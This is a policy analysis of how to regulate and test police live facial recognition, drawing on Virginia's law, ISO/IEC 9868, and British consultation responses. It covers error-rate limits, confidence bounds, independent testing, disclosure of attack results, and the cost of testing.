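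The law also addressed risks that accuracy figures do not measure. Police could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, and an operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a crime. Under the directive, police also had to confirm with the supplier that they were using the algorithm that had met the requirement.

Virginia also went further on publication than the EU or Britain. Each campus police chief had to post a yearly report with the number of searches, the algorithms used and any outside test data, including differences between groups. Local and state police had to post similar information, which the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services analysed in its *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025). The reports had to cover how many searches produced candidates and how many leads examiners passed on, but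 not how many of those leads were wrong.

### What ISO/IEC 9868 adds

ISO/IEC 9868, the 2025 standard on identifying passers-by, covers more of the problems in this field than any of the laws. It has separate clauses on these subjects:

- **Abnormal image quality.** The system should be able to detect poor captures and other unusual inputs, so that staff don't treat a dark smear like a good photograph.
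- **Attacks.** A clause on security evaluation covers presentation attack detection (PAD). The standard draws on ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines the error rates for disguises and fake faces.
- **Outside evaluation.** A third party evaluates performance before the system goes into use.
- **Threshold management.** The match threshold belongs to the monitoring of a working system, together with operational tests and internal audits.

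The standard also requires police to consider four kinds of error in a written risk assessment. The system may miss a listed person, flag an unlisted person, mistake one listed person for another, or fail to capture a face at all. It could fail to capture the face of someone who walks past with their head down, for example, and an accuracy test can leave that person out of its count.

The standard also defines "demographic group" broadly, including people who wear make-up or accessories and people with facial hair. It requires developers to work to reduce differences in error rates between the groups a system will encounter. Read literally, this covers people who wear scarves or glasses as well as ethnic groups, so a supplier who tested only bare faces would have done only part of the required work.

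One recommendation would solve the problem that a threshold of 0.6 means different things in different products. Preferably, a comparison score should translate directly into an expected FPIR and keep that meaning when the watchlist grows. In the standard's example, a score of 10 corresponds to an FPIR of 1%, 20 to 0.1% and 30 to 0.01%:

FPIR = 10^−(1 + score/10)

The College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000 would be a score of 20 on this scale for every product. The scale would not measure the true-positive identification rate (TPIR), and the supplier would need a lot of test data to keep the scale accurate as lighting changes.

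In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the clause on scores, the developer "should aim" for performance that is sufficient for the intended use, but the clause gives no figure for what is sufficient. Two products that a buyer is comparing could therefore both meet the clause even if one misses far more people than the other.

A system conforms only if both the supplier and the organisation that runs it fulfil their responsibilities. For the police, these include monitoring the system and making sure its operators are competent, so a supplier's brochure alone can't establish conformance. ISO doesn't certify products itself, so a buyer should ask who checked a claim of conformance and see the report.

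Facial recognition on officers' phones may fall outside the standard, which excludes systems that identify only people who deliberately take part. The AI Act's definition of remote identification is similarly limited to people who are not actively involved. Someone who poses for an officer's phone might therefore have less protection under both than someone who walks past a camera van, although an error could lead to an arrest just as easily.

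ISO/IEC 9868 is a voluntary standard that gives buyers and suppliers shared definitions and test methods. A police force can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and a legislature can refer to it in a law. Its introduction mentions the EU's AI legislation as a reason for writing it, but following it doesn't by itself give a supplier the legal benefits of a harmonised standard. Nobody can fine a force or stop a deployment solely because the force ignored the standard.

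## Writing a test requirement into regulation

The Home Office will develop Britain's new police code in consultation with a regulator that does not yet exist, so the testing rules are not yet settled. Their drafters must decide where to set out the figures, what the figures limit, who measures them, how much to tell the public and what happens when a system fails.

### Statute, code or technical standard

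Changing a figure in a statute takes a vote in Parliament, which makes the figure hard to weaken but just as hard to correct. The figure may also mean little by itself. Virginia's statute required a true positive rate of 98%, and officials then had to decide which of NIST's many results this applied to.

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, warn that a closed list of technologies would need revising almost as soon as it became law. Their submission comes from PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice. They would put principles such as necessity and scientific validity in the act, and rules on match thresholds and error rates in statutory codes. Gikay (2026), who teaches law at Brunel University of London, proposes a similar division in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal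 Framework*. He adds that European human rights case law accepts a mixture of legislation and codes if the rules are accessible, foreseeable and enforceable.

Experts can revise a technical standard without waiting for Parliament, but nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. Oswald and colleagues cite forensic science, where voluntary guidance did not secure compliance.

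The act could therefore ban police from using a system that has not passed a test under the conditions in which they would use it. The code could set the pass marks, and a standard could define how to measure performance against them. The main risk is that the regulator relaxes the pass marks under pressure from police. To prevent this, the act could let the regulator tighten them on its own but require Parliament's approval to relax them.

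### One limit or many

An overall limit is cheap to test but can hide a serious problem. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory's results imply about one false alert per 1,900 passers-by. That would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, even though the rate for Black women was about 1 in 375. Similarly, a system that finds 90% of listed people by day and 30% after dark would find 78% overall if a fifth of the test took place after dark.

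A drafter could instead limit the ratio between the groups' error rates. When false alerts are rare, though, a single one can change the ratio enormously. A ceiling on the error rate of the worst-served group is easier to test, but it allows a wide relative gap, such as 1 in 1,000 for one group and 1 in 100,000 for another.

Requiring "no statistically significant difference" is the weakest option, because a small test will rarely find one. Big Brother Watch (2026), in its response to the government's consultation, objects to police relying on such a finding for NEC's software. It says that at a threshold of 0.60 the software wrongly flagged 13 Black and Asian people and no white people. Of the 401 volunteers in that test, 168 were white. If the false alerts involved 13 different people, a result with no white people among them would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. If a few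 people caused most of the false alerts, as happened with Corsight, the evidence of a difference would be much weaker.

### Observed rates or confidence bounds

A limit on the observed error rate encourages small tests, because a small test can meet the limit even when the true error rate is high. Yeung and Li, in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, describe a 2019 trial at the Nice Carnival with only eight volunteers in the identity checks. One wore a disguise and another supplied a photograph that was 40 years old. The city reported that the trial was a success. Even if the software had recognised all eight volunteers, its true miss rate could have been as high as 31%.

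A limit on the 95% confidence bound avoids this, because a supplier with little evidence gets a wide confidence interval and fails. However, tests have to be larger, and a good system can fail by chance.

Oswald and colleagues prefer Bayesian statistics, which update an initial estimate as results come in, to tests of statistical significance. The choice hardly matters if a test produces no errors and the Bayesian calculation starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. After 300 passes without a false alert, both methods put the upper limit on the false alert rate at 0.99%. Starting from earlier results could reduce the number of passes needed, but the supplier and regulator would then argue about which earlier results to use.

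### Supplier, police or independent tester

A supplier can test its own product cheaply but has the most to gain from a pass. Yeung and Li cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A facial recognition supplier could gain an unfair advantage just by tuning its software to test footage it has already seen. Testers should therefore keep some footage secret and take the software they test from a working police system.

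A police force knows its own streets and cameras, but it may already have decided that it wants the system, and it may lack money and expertise. In interviews, Oswald and colleagues heard that a rigorous evaluation can take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts forces to accept the supplier's assurances. They also found that the 43 forces in England and Wales often tackle the same problems separately. Big Brother Watch complains that all ten forces then using live facial recognition relied on the test of NEC's software, although some of them used a different product.

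One national test by an independent laboratory would spread the cost, and each force could add the 20-person check at its own sites. The regulator should choose the laboratory and bill the supplier, because laboratories that compete for suppliers' business have a reason to be lenient. This requires a regulator with enough money and specialist staff, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has asked whether the new body will have them.

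### Rules for the test itself

A field test can harm people too. Yeung and Li compared trials that police ran in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020, and called real-world AI testing a largely ungoverned "wild west". They argue that a responsible test must produce sound evidence, protect the people it affects and respect their legal rights.

The London trials fell short as tests of facial recognition. They were also real operations for the people police stopped, and led to nine arrests. The watchlists ranged from 42 to 2,401 people, which made the trials hard to compare, and the force had not defined success in advance. Some officers treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious.

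The Berlin railway station trial was better designed. In its first phase, 312 volunteers carried transmitters that showed when they passed the cameras, so the testers could count misses. But ordinary passengers walked among the volunteers, and the organisers had not told the volunteers about all the data the transmitters collected.

A test requirement should include rules for the tester. The laboratory should publish its plan and pass marks before the test, get informed consent from volunteers and give everyone else a practical way to avoid the cameras. The test watchlist should contain only volunteers and filler images, and officers should not stop anyone because of an alert. Yeung and Li welcome the EU AI Act's requirement that an authority approve a plan before real-world tests of many high-risk systems, though the Act leaves the plans' details to the European Commission.

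### How much to publish about attacks

The ordinary accuracy results should be public in full, including the number of passes and errors for each group and condition, the threshold, the watchlist size and the software version. Outsiders can then catch mistakes such as the contradictory totals from Essex.

Attack results need more care. For example, the laboratory could report publicly that custom masks succeeded in 8% of attempts, but put the file for a printed pattern in a confidential annex for the regulator, the supplier and police security staff.

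Results for concealers are the hardest to publish, because naming an effective disguise tells wanted people what to wear. The public report could group disguises into ordinary clothing, theatrical disguises and computed patterns, and give a success rate for each group. This would still help concealers slightly, but most people can guess that covering the face works, and Parliament needs to know how easily the most determined offenders can avoid a system that scans everyone else.

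The supplier could have 90 days to correct a weakness. The success rate should then become public even if there is no fix, because otherwise a supplier could keep a weakness secret by never repairing it. The regulator should decide what stays confidential, since a force might classify an embarrassing result as a security risk. A court may also need to let a defendant's expert see the annex, for example if the defendant says someone forged the image that led to the arrest.

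### Retests and failures

Gikay recommends periodic re-certification. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but a supplier could change the software the day after passing. Requiring a complete retest after every update would solve that problem, but it would be very expensive and might discourage suppliers from fixing faults.

A cheaper rule would require different tests for different changes. A replay of stored footage could be enough after a software update, while a new camera, lens or lamp would require new walks. The live stop rules from the section on monitoring could trigger an investigation at any time, and every certificate could expire after three years. Stored footage slowly becomes less like the pictures from newer cameras, which makes replays a weaker test.

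A failed test does not have to end all use of a system. If the system fails only in the rain, police can keep using it on dry days. If it produces too many false alerts, shortening the watchlist may be enough to fix the problem. For example, if the upper bound on FPIR is 1 in 500 with 2,000 images on the watchlist, it would be about 1 in 1,000 with 1,000 images under the scaling rule.

Oswald and colleagues would make unauthorised use an offence, which goes further than the court injunctions the government plans. Automatically suspending a system that fails its test would be quicker than either, because nobody would have to go to court first. But it could also stop a useful system after an unlucky result, so the supplier needs a way to have the system retested.

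Allowing unlimited retests would undermine the limit on error rates. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test based on a 95% confidence bound, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The regulator should publish the result of every attempt and require a documented change to the system before the next attempt.

### A specimen requirement

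The following illustration for live facial recognition has not been adopted by any government. "Bound" means the 95% confidence bound. All limits apply at a single match threshold and at the largest watchlist the police may use.

| Part | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Condition bands | Daylight: at least 500 lux at face height. Low light: under 500 lux, with half the passes under 50 lux. Rain. Ordinary face coverings. |
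| TPIR floor | Lower bound of at least 80% in daylight, 70% in low light and rain, and 50% with face coverings |
| FPIR ceiling | Upper bound of at most 1 in 1,000 for the worst-served of six groups, in every band |
| Impostor attacks | Upper bound on successful attempts of at most 10% for each type of object |
| Concealers | Report CAPNIR for each type of disguise, beside the same people's miss rate without it. No limit. |
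| Tester | A laboratory that the regulator chooses, plus a 20-person check at each site |
| After a failure | No use in any band the system has failed |

The condition bands specify light levels in lux, a unit of illumination, because a measured figure prevents arguments about when dusk begins. The rule about 50 lux stops a tester from running every "low light" test just after sunset. Any set of bands leaves gaps, and this one does not cover fog, a low winter sun or a face covering worn after dark.

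Without a TPIR floor, a supplier could meet the FPIR ceiling by raising the threshold until the system found almost nobody. The 80% floor lies between the two British results of 89% and 51%. The other floors are guesses, because neither trial reported separate results for those conditions, and the regulator should revise them after the first tests. The code should also specify whether the floors apply to results with recent or older reference photographs, since recent ones make them easier to reach.

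The ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on the false positive identification rate (FPIR) comes from the College of Policing. It is much stricter here because it applies to the upper confidence bound for the worst-served group. The ceiling is still loose compared with current performance, but testing against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take ten times as many passes. Records from live deployments are an easier way to check a tighter overall rate, but they can't be used to check the rate for each group because police don't know the demographic makeup of the crowd.

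The six groups are women and men from three broad ethnic categories (Asian, Black and white). They leave out many people, including children. Big Brother Watch reports seeing the Metropolitan Police misidentify children in school uniform and stop them for long periods, so a drafter has good reason to add under-18s as a seventh group.

**Impostor attacks.** A successful impostor can send officers after the wrong person and make it appear that the person being impersonated was somewhere they never were. To show that custom masks succeed less than 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 different masks and no successes. The masks would cost about $87,000, based on Europol's price of about $3,000 each. A 5% limit would require 59 masks, costing about $177,000. The limit would cover only the kinds of objects tested. It would also encourage a higher match threshold, which makes it easier for people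 hiding their identity to avoid a match.

**Concealers.** This section sets no limit on CAPNIR, the share of disguised passes in which the system fails to identify the concealer, because there is no good basis for choosing one. The result depends heavily on the disguise, and a full face covering can defeat any system that relies on faces. A limit might also encourage suppliers to issue alerts for covered faces, which would lead police to stop people who cover theirs lawfully. Without a limit, however, a system that any scarf defeats could pass. The regulator could set one for disguises that use ordinary clothing once it has results from several products.

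The specimen also leaves out the people who check alerts. Oswald and colleagues criticise the National Physical Laboratory's tests for the same omission, and say that a human check is not enough if the working culture makes it hard to disagree with the software. The code could fill this gap by requiring the operator exercise described in the section on monitoring, which uses recorded lookalikes.

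### What the test would cost

Six groups and four bands make 24 combinations, or cells. By the rule of three, showing that a cell's FPIR is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent passes without a false alert, so all 24 cells need about 72,000. If the test watchlist is ten times as long as the operational one and the scaling rule holds, the equivalent limit is 1 in 100, and each cell needs only about 300 passes.

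Requiring no false alerts would make the test much stricter than the limit. The laboratory estimated that Corsight, with a watchlist of 1,800, gave about 1 false alert in 57,000 passes. A system with that rate in every group would be 57 times better than the limit, yet it would have only a 28% chance of getting through all 24 cells without a false alert. Allowing one false alert per cell requires more passes but raises its chance to 92%.

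The table assumes that each volunteer makes one pass in each band and receives £200, an invented figure.

| Test watchlist | False alerts allowed per cell | Passes per cell | Total passes | Volunteers | Volunteer pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational size | 0 | 3,000 | 72,000 | 18,000 | £3.6 million |
| Operational size | 1 | 4,750 | 114,000 | 28,500 | £5.7 million |
| Ten times as long | 0 | 300 | 7,200 | 1,800 | £360,000 |
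| Ten times as long | 1 | 475 | 11,400 | 2,850 | £570,000 |

The last row is the best choice. Paying its volunteers would cost about 5% of the £11 million the government invested in LFR vans, though staff, equipment and the site would cost extra. The laboratory can also measure the TPIR from the same video by replaying it with the volunteers on the watchlist.

The laboratory has to choose the number of passes in advance. If it stopped at 300 when there were no errors and continued to 475 when there was one, a system exactly at the error limit would meet the requirement in a cell about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

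Using fewer people and having each walk more often would save money, but false alerts cluster in a few people, so each person counts only once per cell of the table.

Testing with a longer watchlist saves nothing if the algorithm keeps FPIR constant however long the list is. With such an algorithm, an FPIR of 1 in 100 on the long list would also mean 1 in 100 on the short one, which is ten times the limit. The laboratory can check for this by lowering the threshold until false alerts are common and comparing the FPIR on the two lists. The longer list also needs the same mix of people and image quality as the operational one.

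A watchlist 100 times as long would cut the number of passes to about 30 per cell, but 30 people are too few to represent a group such as all Asian women. Some of the apparent reduction in testing would come from no longer covering a reasonable variety of faces.

Testing on the street would also burden the public. During the laboratory's 2022 trial, about 33 members of the public passed the cameras for every volunteer pass. At that ratio, 11,400 volunteer passes would mean scanning about 377,000 people. Most of the walks should therefore take place on a closed site, with volunteers as the crowd. A smaller street trial would still be necessary, because the problems that caused so many misses in Chelmsford might not appear on a closed site.

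### Which disputes could testing settle?

Gikay, Oswald and colleagues, and Big Brother Watch all want an oversight body to set testing standards. They disagree mainly about what police may do while evidence is missing.

Oswald and colleagues would prohibit police from using facial recognition unless they meet the legal conditions, following the model of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance powers such as interception. Live use would fall into the highest of three risk tiers, so the regulator would have to approve the underlying science, certify the product and authorise the use. For retrospective searches, in the middle tier, police would notify the regulator and register their test results. The argument for this approach is that the public should not bear the risk of an untested system, though police may have to wait for a tool that would have worked.

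Gikay favours incremental regulation and opposes bans and moratoria, arguing that these prevent police from gathering the evidence that good rules require. He points out that the Metropolitan Police arrested more than 900 wanted people in one year with live facial recognition, and warns that unworkable standards could make the technology useless. He would still require independent tests before deployment.

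Volunteer trials weaken the argument that a ban would prevent learning. The Berlin trial measured accuracy without looking for anyone the police wanted, so a ban with an exception for such trials would allow nearly everything in the specimen. Such trials would not show how many wanted people walk past a police van or whether deployments reduce crime. Gikay's concern about unworkable standards is easier to test. The 28% pass rate shows that a rule allowing no errors would reject good products, while a rule allowing one false alert per cell would usually accept them.

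Testing could also help settle the argument about whether facial recognition reduces crime. The Home Office reports that overall crime in the area of the Croydon pilot fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, but that comparison cannot separate the cameras' effect from other changes. Commenting on the Essex pause, Big Brother Watch (2026) cited a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime. An accuracy trial can't measure the effect on crime, but police could choose deployment places and days at random from a suitable list and compare their crime levels with those of the places and days not chosen.

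Big Brother Watch's deepest objection is that people should not have to identify themselves to police unless officers suspect them of something. Live cameras check everyone who passes, so even a perfectly accurate system would check 29,980 unlisted people to find 20 listed ones. The group says, "Indiscriminate mass surveillance can never be a proportionate interference with human rights". Better accuracy could even strengthen the objection, because a system that never misses anyone is a more powerful means of tracking people.

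The usual reply is that the intrusion is brief. Gikay notes that the Metropolitan Police delete biometric data from LFR immediately or within 24 hours. Big Brother Watch answers that brief scans add up as cameras spread, until people can no longer avoid them. Error rates can't settle that disagreement, but a test helps people who are willing to weigh the intrusion against the benefit. In the example crowd, police scan about 1,700 people for each listed person they find if TPIR is 90%, and about 3,000 if it is 50%.

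Public support also depends on the purpose. In a government survey of 3,920 people that Gikay cites, 88–89% accepted live facial recognition for terrorism and murder, but only 56% accepted it for antisocial behaviour. The software's error rates would be the same in both cases. The act should therefore state that passing the accuracy test does not by itself make a deployment lawful. Parliament should decide separately which purposes, if any, justify scanning a crowd.
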